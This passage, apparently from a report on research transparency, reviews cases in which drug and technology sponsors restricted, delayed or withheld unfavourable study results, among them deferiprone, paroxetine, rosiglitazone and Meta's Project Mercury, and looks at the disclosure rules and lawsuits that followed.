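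The university could have helped her sooner. It acknowledged that Apotex was behaving inappropriately, and the dean of medicine made some ineffective requests to the company, but the university did little else until January 1999. At the time it was discussing a donation from Apotex, and in 1998 the two sides agreed in principle on C$30 million for the university and its hospitals. Thompson and colleagues warn that such negotiations can make it hard for administrators to stay objective. Naylor, who became dean of medicine in 1999, later wrote a commentary on the affair subtitled "time to move on".

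### Does a warning have to prove right?

Later evidence on deferiprone was more favourable than Olivieri's early results. European regulators licensed the drug in 1999 for patients who could not use deferoxamine. A 2002 study of biopsies from 56 patients found no sign that deferiprone made liver scarring worse, though several of the study's authors had run trials for Apotex. In an Apotex-sponsored randomised trial of 61 patients in 2006, deferiprone removed more iron from the heart than deferoxamine did.

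The FDA approved deferiprone in 2011 for patients whose existing iron-removal treatment was inadequate. In the analysis behind that decision, ferritin, a blood marker of stored iron, fell by at least 20 percent in half of 236 patients. The drug therefore worked well for many people and poorly for many others, which is compatible with Olivieri's concern about loss of effect. Her suspicion about liver scarring has less support. Deferiprone remains licensed, with a prominent warning about a different danger, a severe loss of white blood cells.

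Thompson and colleagues argue that none of this affects whether she was right to warn her patients. Under the legal and ethical standards they cite, an investigator who has reasonable grounds to believe she has identified a significant risk must tell participants, even if other experts disagree. Participants have to decide whether to stay in a trial using only the evidence available at the time. If the duty applied only to warnings that later proved correct, no investigator could know whether she had to warn participants until the follow-up study was complete.

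One objection is that this duty gives too much power to one worried doctor. A false alarm about deferiprone could have harmed patients, because some who gave up the tablets might have found the infusions unbearable and gone without treatment. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence. Olivieri met a sensible standard, because she had results from repeated biopsies, the most accurate measure of the drug's long-term effect, and the chair of an ethics board with no stake in deferiprone had agreed that patients should know.

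Apotex did make one reasonable request: that the full ethics board, not the chair alone, consider the matter. The chair refused. A quick hearing might have produced a consent form that described both Olivieri's finding and the company's objections. Patients could then have understood that the evidence was disputed, and Apotex would have had less reason to say they were being misled.

Apotex also made the disagreement harder to resolve by ending the trials. Olivieri had proposed a new study to find out why some patients stopped responding. The randomised trial had 66 patients, 59 of them in Toronto. Apotex continued it with the seven in Montreal, who were far too few to show whether deferiprone worked as well as deferoxamine.

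James Kahn, another UCSF researcher, had a contract that protected his right to publish, but he still faced a legal claim. He led a trial of Remune, an experimental HIV treatment from the Immune Response Corporation, in about 2,500 patients. The trial ended early, in 1999, because the treatment showed no benefit. The company wanted his paper to include its own more favourable analysis of a subgroup. When he and his co-authors refused, the company, which controlled the data, withheld some of the final results. They published a less complete paper without those data in 2000, and the company sought at least $7 million in damages. This time, UCSF supported the researcher.

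### The journal editors' rule

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors opposed contracts that denied investigators independent access to the data or required a sponsor's consent before they submitted a paper. Many of their journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. Editors could refuse to consider a paper if the sponsor had controlled that decision.

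By December 2015 the committee was advising authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their ability to publish independently "when and where they choose". This is still the central principle, and the January 2026 revision on access to data reinforces it.

The editors' main sanction is to reject the paper, which does not deter a sponsor that wants to suppress the result. If JAMA had applied the 2001 rule to Dong in 1994, it could have rejected her paper because of the clause she was trying to escape. The rule works better before a study begins, when a sponsor that hopes for a favourable result in a leading journal has a reason to leave the veto out of the contract. The sponsor cannot easily put it back when the result is bad. The rule also has no effect on warnings to patients, who may need them long before there is a paper to submit.

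### How common the restrictions are

Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University surveyed American medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002, just after the editors had issued their new guidelines. Duke Health described the survey as the first study of compliance with them. Of 122 schools, 108 took part, and the median school had signed 103 agreements for individual trial sites in the previous year. The median score for ensuring that authors could see all the data from multicentre trials was 1 percent.

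HealthDay (2002) reported that university lawyers told the researchers they felt "powerless" to change the contracts. A company running a trial at dozens of hospitals can replace any hospital that objects, so each has little bargaining power unless the others also refuse the terms.

In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked medical schools which terms they would accept in contracts with trial sponsors, and in 2005 they published the answers from 107 schools. About 85 percent said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The schools disagreed more about other powers. For example, 41 percent would let a sponsor forbid investigators to share data with third parties after the trial, 34 percent would not, and the rest were unsure. Administrators were describing their own standards, so the contracts they signed may have given sponsors more control than these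 answers suggest.

Studies of trial protocols avoid that problem, though they miss restrictions that appear only in a separate contract. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995, and of 44 more from 2004. Forty of the earlier protocols and 41 of the later ones restricted publication. The sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

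The largest study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), covered 647 protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 (70 percent) mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86 percent), the company could disapprove or at least review a paper.

The 86 percent includes agreements that may have given companies only a right to comment, not a veto. Kasenda and colleagues combined the two because the wording was often too vague to separate them reliably. This vagueness is itself a problem, because a researcher who does not know whether the sponsor can block a paper may not risk trying to publish it.

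The published papers usually did not disclose these terms. For 197 of the 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, the paper did not mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested the authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol contained a restriction.

None of these surveys shows how often sponsors used their powers. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 61 percent of trials with restrictive agreements led to a full paper, compared with 72 percent of trials without restrictions. The unrestricted group had only 39 trials, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Compulsory trial registration later made missing papers easier to notice, but it did not show who had stopped them.

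In a survey of about 2,100 American life scientists that JAMA published alongside Dong's paper, 410 reported that they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28 percent, or about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The answers do not show whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay.

More recent evidence is scarce. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) covers 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, 29 restricted publication. Across all 42, the sponsor could delay a paper in 21, require investigators to comply with its comments in 13, and end the trial for any reason in 23, as Apotex did in Toronto. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality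 agreements to obtain the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses.

They also checked what the volunteers had been told. Thirty of the trials restricted publication, and none of their consent forms mentioned it. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, but these volunteers had no way of knowing that the sponsor could delay the results or change how the researchers described them.

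## 2004 to 2013: compulsory disclosure and the follow-up study

Research contracts could keep a trial out of the journals, and in early 2004 no US law generally required companies to disclose trial results elsewhere. That June, Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. He accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" for suppressing data from at least four trials in adolescents, as Dyer reported in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (2004).

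### Paroxetine and the New York settlement

A leaked company memo had described a 1998 trial in which paroxetine did not help adolescents, and had recommended managing the release of the results to limit the commercial damage. Worldwide sales of the drug were nearly $5 billion in 2003. According to CMAJ (2004), the lawsuit also alleged that GSK had concealed studies indicating that paroxetine could lead to suicidal behaviour in children.

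Spitzer relied on a consumer-protection law against deception and concealment. He argued that a company could not call a drug remarkably effective based on one positive study while withholding others that challenged the claim. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* cites the Wall Street Journal, which called this approach novel because the undisclosed research could be interpreted in various ways. The approach also depended on what GSK had told doctors, so a company that hid the same trials but made no claims about treating children would have been harder to sue.

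GSK called the charges unfounded. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already shared the data through posters, letters to health professionals and meetings, and that it was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. Those channels could have reached some specialists but missed a family doctor deciding whether to prescribe paroxetine to a teenager.

Under the settlement of August 2004, GSK paid $2.5 million and did not admit breaking the law. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance Pursuant to Executive Law Section 63, Subdivision 15* required GSK to post online a summary of every study it had sponsored that ended after December 27, 2000. It also had to post older studies that could affect a doctor's judgment about any drug it was actively promoting. For drugs already on the market, GSK normally had ten months after a new study ended to post its summary. GSK's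 chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years.

The settlement had gaps. For a new drug, the ten months began when GSK first marketed it, so the deadline might never arrive for a drug that failed in testing. GSK also kept sole discretion over whether to give researchers the underlying data. But it did have to make reasonable efforts to keep its future research contracts free of clauses that would block the summaries.

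British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had been late in telling the medicines regulator about paroxetine's risks for under-18s. They ended the case without charges because the laws in force at the time were too weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

### What the journals left out

The settlement covered one company, but Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) studied a whole class of drugs in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials.

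| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Unfavourable or unclear | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals had published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51, or 94 percent, appeared favourable. The FDA had judged only 51 percent of all 74 favourable. On average, the published papers made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

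The regulator had all of this information, but doctors did not. The study measured whether the drugs worked, not whether they caused harm. It also could not show whether sponsors had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

Publication has since improved. In an update on newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that published reports agreed with the FDA's conclusions for all 15 favourable trials, but for fewer than half of the unfavourable ones (7 of 15). Among older antidepressants, this was true of only 3 of 36 unfavourable or unclear trials.

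### A legal deadline for results

Congress made disclosure a general duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007. A sponsor must register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must name the main outcome so that readers can see whether the sponsor later reports a different one.

The sponsor must normally post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The results must include the main and secondary outcomes, any appropriate statistical tests and the adverse events (Gottfried, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). The duty also covers trials that end early, so a drug company could not avoid it by stopping a study, as the sugar foundation did when it refused to extend Project 259. Under rules issued in 2016,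 the duty applies whether or not the product is approved (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026).

The one-year deadline is too late to give an early warning. If a patient suffers liver failure in the third month of a two-year trial, the public may not see the result until almost three years after the injury. The law also excludes phase 1 drug trials, the initial small tests in people, where some signs of harm first appear. Patients still depend on the faster confidential reports to the FDA.

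Many sponsors missed the deadline. Duke Health's *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (2015) describes a study of more than 13,000 trials from the law's first five years. Within a year, 13.4 percent had results in the database. The rate was 17 percent for trials funded by industry, 8.1 percent for those funded by the National Institutes of Health and 5.7 percent for those with other academic or government funding. MDedge reports that 38.3 percent had results posted at any time during the study period. Not every late or missing result was a violation, because the law then allowed delays for many products awaiting approval.

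Industry had the strongest commercial reason to hide bad results but reported more often than universities did, so concealment cannot explain most of the failures to report. Some researchers probably did not know the law or lacked staff to do the paperwork, though readers lose the information in either case.

The latest official figure is better, but it does not count late results as failures. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 percent of trials that were highly likely to be covered and were past their deadline had no results at all. It had written on March 30 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* cites another analysis in which as many as 59 percent of trials missed the deadline.

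Before fining anyone, the FDA sends a formal notice and allows 30 days for correction. After that it can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year for one trial. By July 2026 its page *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight notices since 2021 and no fines. That is about one notice for every 400 trials in the March mailing. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The Duchesnay letter concerned a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

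### Rosiglitazone: a warning from the register

The first results GSK posted after the paroxetine settlement came from 65 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. The FDA had approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart, although heart and circulatory disease causes most deaths among people with diabetes.

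*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials of the diabetes drug that had lasted more than 24 weeks. The two outside researchers found 35 of these through the register that GSK had to keep under a settlement about an antidepressant for teenagers, and 26 of the 35 had never appeared in a journal. The register therefore supplied most of the evidence for a warning about rosiglitazone.

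They calculated an odds ratio for heart attacks of 1.43. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. For rare events it is close to the ratio of the risks, so the estimate meant about 43 percent more heart attacks on rosiglitazone. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.98. For death from cardiovascular causes, the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

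Simply adding up the heart attacks gives a different answer:

| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) |
| The other 40 | 44 of 11,469 (0.38%) | 22 of 6,754 (0.33%) |
| Total | 86 of 15,560 (0.55%) | 72 of 12,283 (0.59%) |

Rosiglitazone has the higher rate in every row except the total. ADOPT followed its patients for about four years, so more of them had heart attacks, and two-thirds of its patients were in the comparison groups. Combining the patients from all the trials therefore makes the comparison treatments look worse than they were. Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results.

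The estimate implies about 2.5 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients over the length of the trials, if the comparison patients' overall rate is used as the baseline. The confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7. Although the risk to each patient is small, it is serious for a drug that millions take.

Nissen and Wolski's finding was still preliminary. Most of the trials had no independent check on which events were heart attacks, and they had only summary figures, not patient records. They acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the result. They left out six otherwise eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and other statisticians who handled such trials differently got smaller estimates. Nissen also disclosed research support from several drug companies, including Takeda, which made the rival drug pioglitazone.

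GSK had done a similar pooled analysis and given it to the FDA in August 2006. It found about 30 percent more events caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The FDA was still reviewing the analysis nine months later, when Nissen and Wolski published theirs, and it issued a public safety alert the same day.

### The follow-up study and its re-analysis

GSK was already sponsoring RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people with diabetes. Half added rosiglitazone to an older drug and half took a combination of older drugs. The main outcome was a hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes.

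The researchers had not planned to publish interim results, but they did so two weeks after the meta-analysis appeared. Hospitalization or death from cardiovascular causes, the trial's primary outcome, was 8 percent more frequent on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 11 percent lower to 31 percent higher. The researchers called the findings inconclusive and said there were too few heart attacks to judge that risk. Heart failure was clearly more common on the drug, at about twice the rate, a risk the label already warned of.

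The report gave worried patients some information, but it put the trial at risk. Doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, so participants could have left after reading the news.

RECORD's final results appeared in 2009. The main outcome was equally common in both groups. Cardiovascular deaths were 16 percent lower on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 41 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Given that upper limit, an increase as large as the original estimate of 64 percent is implausible.

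The result for heart attacks was much less clear. There were 64 in the rosiglitazone group and 56 in the comparison group, an increase of 14 percent, with a confidence interval from a 20 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase. That interval includes the 43 percent increase that had caused the alarm. A trial needs about 245 heart attacks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase that large. RECORD had 120, which gave it roughly an even chance.

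In 2010 Nissen and Wolski updated their meta-analysis and concluded that rosiglitazone had an "unfavorable benefit-to-risk ratio" (Formulary Watch, *Rosiglitazone use increases odds of myocardial infarction, confirmed*). An FDA reviewer had examined files from the RECORD trial and argued that the trial team had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug. In September the European Medicines Agency suspended rosiglitazone. On the same day the FDA restricted it, mainly to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines.

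The FDA also required GSK to have independent experts re-examine RECORD. A team at Duke University reviewed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, and its results were very close to the originals. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift the restrictions, because the evidence did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard older drugs.

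The re-analysis answered the charge that the original team had misclassified events. It could not recover events that nobody had recorded, remove any effect of doctors knowing who took the drug, or make up for the trial having too few heart attacks.

### Who should run a follow-up study

GSK paid for RECORD and for its re-examination. A sponsor often has to pay, because it holds the data and few others have the money or the motive. Independence therefore depends mostly on who chooses the question and who can see the patient records. Nissen and Wolski wanted GSK to give its records to an outside academic centre, which would have allowed a better analysis within months without recruiting new patients.

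RECORD's designers had chosen its main outcome years before the alarm, which protected the trial from the suspicion that GSK had picked an outcome to suit itself. But it also meant that the trial was not designed to answer the new question. The TIDE trial, which the FDA had required GSK to run, was better suited to that question. It was to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone and placebo in about 16,000 people, but the FDA halted it in 2010 after about 1,300 had joined.

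There was a good ethical reason to halt the trial, since few patients would want to risk a suspect drug when a similar one was available. But halting it left open whether pioglitazone was safer for the heart, and many patients had to choose between the two drugs. If a sponsor and regulator start a well-designed trial at the first sign of trouble, they are more likely to finish it before the evidence becomes too alarming to continue.

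The plan should specify in advance what result would confirm the concern, how many events the study needs and when anyone may look at the data. Otherwise a company can keep testing until it gets a reassuring answer, a temptation AI developers also face when they repeat tests of their own models. Critics need a plan too, since they can search many outcomes until one looks dangerous. From the start, people who do not know which treatment a patient took should classify the outcomes. The independent review of RECORD came only after the FDA had restricted the drug, so three more years passed before the restrictions ended.

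Meanwhile, patients needed advice that matched the evidence. From November 2007, rosiglitazone's American label carried a prominent warning about reduced blood flow to the heart and fairly described the evidence as inconclusive. Switching to pioglitazone was a reasonable precaution, but it carried a possible risk that doctors did not yet know about. In 2011, the FDA warned that long-term use of pioglitazone might increase the risk of bladder cancer.

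The correction was much less visible than the warning. The 2007 meta-analysis appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine and made headlines worldwide, while the re-analysis of RECORD appeared six years later in a specialist heart journal. By then the drug's main patent had expired and few Americans were taking it, so GSK had little reason to publicise the result. A journal or regulator that publicises a warning could promise to give the follow-up result the same prominence, whatever it is. Early warnings would also do less harm, because a company with a safe product could expect a public correction.

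### Studies the FDA orders after approval

The 2007 Act also gave the FDA power to order a company to study a drug that was already approved. Previously the FDA had mostly relied on companies' promises to do such studies. It can use the power to assess a known serious risk, to investigate signs of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the data suggest there may be one. The FDA must first find that ordinary side-effect reports and its monitoring of medical databases would not be enough. It can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not answer the question.

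The company still runs the study itself, but it must propose a timetable and report on its progress. If it misses the agreed dates without good cause, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 for a violation, and the fines can rise to $10 million if the violation continues.

Some studies proceed very slowly. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 only 21 had joined, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was meant to assess.

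KFF Health News found hundreds of delayed studies in the agency's data, some more than ten years late. A spokesperson for the US health department replied that delays can have legitimate causes and do not show that a product has an unresolved safety problem. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports the more encouraging finding that companies completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results.

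Both findings can be true, because a study that finishes eight years late is eventually counted as complete but was counted as delayed for those eight years. During that time, patients were taking the drug without the study's results. The manufacturer can keep selling the drug during the delay, and patients who can get it on prescription have little reason to join a trial. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that they would normally require one clinical trial for approval instead of two, which will leave more questions to follow-up studies.

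## 2019 to 2026: Meta's halted experiment on leaving Facebook

Unlike drug companies, social media companies do not have to test their products on people before releasing them, so what they know about their effect on users' mental health comes largely from research they choose to do. In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out what happens to people who stop using its apps. People in a pilot study reported feeling better after a week without Facebook. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result.

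The public learned of the experiment in November 2025 from an unredacted brief in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote the brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (Lieff Cabraser, 2025), and chose which internal Meta documents to quote. Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from those quotations.

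### A week without Facebook

Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. It hired the research firm Nielsen to help. The researchers wanted to measure political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social contact, using surveys, the apps' activity records and data on phone use.

Random assignment matters because heavy users of an app differ from light users in other ways. Lonely people may spend more time on Facebook because they are lonely, and a survey would then find a link between loneliness and Facebook use even if the app were harmless. If chance decides who quits, the groups start out alike on average. In internal documents, Meta's staff called the project "one of our first causal approaches" and thought its design much better than that of outside research.

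In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring one's own life against other people's). The slides with this result date from September 2020.

The brief's account of the pilot does not give the number of participants or the size of any of the four falls. The slides presumably show both, but IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reported in July 2026 that the underlying documents were still largely not public. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large the improvement was or how strong the evidence for it is.

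### The allegation and the reply

The plaintiffs allege that Meta stopped the work because it disliked the result. According to the brief, the company decided that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Some staff disagreed, and one wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether anyone could really claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee feared that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco companies.

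Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the pilot had failed as research. In posts quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he wrote that Meta had designed the study to overcome participants' expectations and had begun with a pilot "to see if these efforts would work". He said that they did not and that Meta ended the study for that reason. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

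### Expectation effects

Participants in the pilot knew whether they had quit. A drug trial can give its comparison group a placebo, but there is no placebo for a week off Facebook. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it. That expectation may improve their mood, or it may only change how they answer the survey. Random assignment does not remove these effects because, although both groups start with the same beliefs on average, only the people who quit have reason to expect an improvement.

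Suppose the quitters rate their week at 6.4 out of 10 and everyone else rates theirs at 6.0. The difference of 0.4 could come from leaving Facebook, from expectations, or from both, and comparing the two groups does not show how much each contributed.

If Meta had asked participants beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, it could have checked Stone's account by comparing those who did with those who didn't. If people who thought Facebook was harmless improved just as much, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to expectations. If only those who thought it was bad for them improved, that would fit Stone's account but not prove it, because people whom Facebook really does upset are also likely to think it is bad for them. Stone did not publish figures for such a comparison.

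### What other experiments found

Outside researchers had already run similar studies. In a 2015 Danish experiment with 1,095 people, a week's break increased life satisfaction, according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found*. In 2018, economists led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow ran a four-week experiment with 2,743 American users. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) reports that people who left were more satisfied with their lives, though most returned to Facebook afterwards.

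The largest experiments took place in the six weeks before the US election of November 2020, starting at about the time of the Mercury slides. They covered 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. About 27 percent were paid to stay off the platform for the full six weeks, and the others for only the first week.

This design partly addresses the expectation problem. As Dnews' *Τι θα συμβεί αν κλείσουμε Facebook και Instagram για 6 εβδομάδες;* explains, everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, which reduces the risk of a spurious result. Some risk remains because, by the end, each group knew whether it was still off the app or had gone back.

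*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving Facebook slightly improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations. According to Dnews, the researchers likened this to 3.8 percent of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, but NDTV notes that it was not statistically significant under stricter tests. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25. Both patterns were found in exploratory analysis, so a new study is needed to confirm them.

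Effects this small are hard to detect. A simple two-group comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With 250 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, roughly four times as large. If Mercury's pilot was small, a clear improvement on four measures would be surprising. Chance or participants' expectations might explain it, or the first week away from Facebook might help more than later weeks.

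Meta allowed some research of this kind. Rai's *Quitting Facebook, Instagram?* reports that researchers on the 2020 experiments used internal Meta data to check who had stayed off the apps. Meta must therefore have cooperated before it knew whether the results would be favorable. But Allcott and colleagues did not release a working paper until April 2025.

### Why did Meta stop?

Meta's explanation is scientifically reasonable and predates the lawsuit. The plaintiffs' own quotations show that people inside Meta were blaming media coverage at the time. In that respect the record is better than the one for Project 259, where the sponsor's only recorded comment was "nil".

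Some of the plaintiffs' evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The remark about tobacco companies begins "if the results are bad", which suggests that the employee wrote it before knowing the results. It shows that staff foresaw the temptation to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that managers gave in to it. The researcher who defended the causal finding was referring to the result on social comparison. That was the least surprising of the four results, since people who leave Facebook see fewer posts to compare themselves with.

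But the explanation is incomplete. If Meta began with a pilot to see whether it could control expectations, someone should have written down beforehand how they would judge the result. Such a document would be the best evidence for Stone's account, but neither side has quoted one.

Meta's reasoning would also have given it grounds to accept a welcome result and reject an unwelcome one. News coverage of Facebook was hostile, so participants' expectations would tend to make quitting look beneficial. If the pilot had found no benefit despite those expectations, Meta could reasonably have called the result especially convincing.

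The failure of one method was a reason for Meta to try another. It could have randomly varied what it told participants about earlier research. Suppose quitters outscored the others by 0.5 points among people who had heard that quitting helps, and by 0.2 among people who had heard that the evidence was mixed. The 0.3-point difference would be due to what participants had just heard. The remaining 0.2 might be a real effect of quitting, though beliefs from years of news coverage could still contribute.

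The phone data could have helped too, because expectations are less likely to distort a record of late-night use than an answer about mood. Meta might also have changed the app for some users without telling them, showing them fewer posts that invite comparison. People cannot have expectations about a change they do not notice, but experimenting on their moods without their knowledge would need strong ethical justification. The month-long study would at least have shown whether the benefit lasted, but it would not have settled the matter on its own, because expectations can also last a month.

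Most likely, Meta had a real reason to distrust the pilot and little desire to fix it. The documents quoted so far do not prove that Meta stopped because of the result itself.

They also don't explain the decision not to publish. Stone said the pilot confirmed what public studies had already found. If so, publishing it would have done Meta little scientific harm, and other researchers could have learned from its failed attempt to control expectations. Meta's silence also did less harm because anyone could already read that people felt better after leaving Facebook, though not that Meta had seen the same thing in its own experiment.

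### No duty to report or publish

No law required Meta to report the pilot's result to a regulator or to publish it. The duties on makers of chemicals, pesticides and drugs do not apply to makers of social media apps. The school districts argue that Meta had a duty to warn students, parents and schools about known dangers, but a company can give a warning without releasing a study.

If a rule like the one for pesticides had applied and the result was reportable, Meta would have had to tell an agency in 2020 why it stopped the experiment, five years before Stone gave his reason. Meta would also have needed its researchers' agreement to dismiss the finding as faulty data, and at least one of them thought part of the finding was sound.

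Meta did have to answer Congress truthfully, and the plaintiffs say it did not. In December 2020 it answered "No" to written questions from the Senate about whether it could determine if increased use by teenage girls had "any correlation" with increased signs of depression or with increased signs of anxiety. The pilot does not directly contradict this, because the brief does not say that any teenage girls took part. The answer is still hard to defend, because correlation is much easier to measure than cause, and Meta had activity records and had already surveyed teenagers about their moods.

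### The trials of 2026

Meta had no duty to disclose its research, so state attorneys general relied on consumer-protection law, as New York had done against GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine. New Mexico's case reached a jury first. In closing, the state's lawyer said that young people had lost control of the time they spent on Meta's products and that "Meta knew that and it didn't disclose it" (Fortune, 2026). Meta's lawyer had told the jury that the company repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, 2026). Those warnings were about what other people post, so a parent would not learn from them what Meta's research had found about ordinary use.

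DRG News (2026) reported that in March the jury found Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, jurors counted violations by deciding how many people under 18 had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if informed. They settled on 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The jury penalised Meta for leaving users uninformed about risks, but did not rule that it should have published a particular study.

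The judge held a second phase in May. *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) describes how a Meta witness criticised the state's evidence for showing correlation, not causation. Randomised experiments like Mercury are designed to test causation, but Meta had stopped Mercury at the pilot stage.

In August the judge found that problematic social media use was a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. To support this finding, the judge cited two advisories from the US Surgeon General and a psychiatrist's testimony, but not Mercury. Other parts of the judgment used Meta's internal research, including a 2022 presentation in which 18.3 percent of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use.

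In September, a second New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists privacy, hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of the lies, but does not list research on well-being.

At a trial in Tennessee in August, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private. He said he had learned from a famous leak that such research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Internal surveys that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 are easy to misread. In one, 41 percent of teenagers who felt unattractive said the feeling had started on Instagram. A careless reader could take this to mean 41 percent of all teenagers, or treat the teenagers' own explanation as proof that Instagram caused the feeling.

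Keeping the surveys secret did not prevent the misreading, because they leaked. Meta then released annotated versions, and some researchers complained that the notes unfairly discredited their work. One said the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing". Meta would have been more likely to be believed if it had published the surveys first, with their methods and limits.

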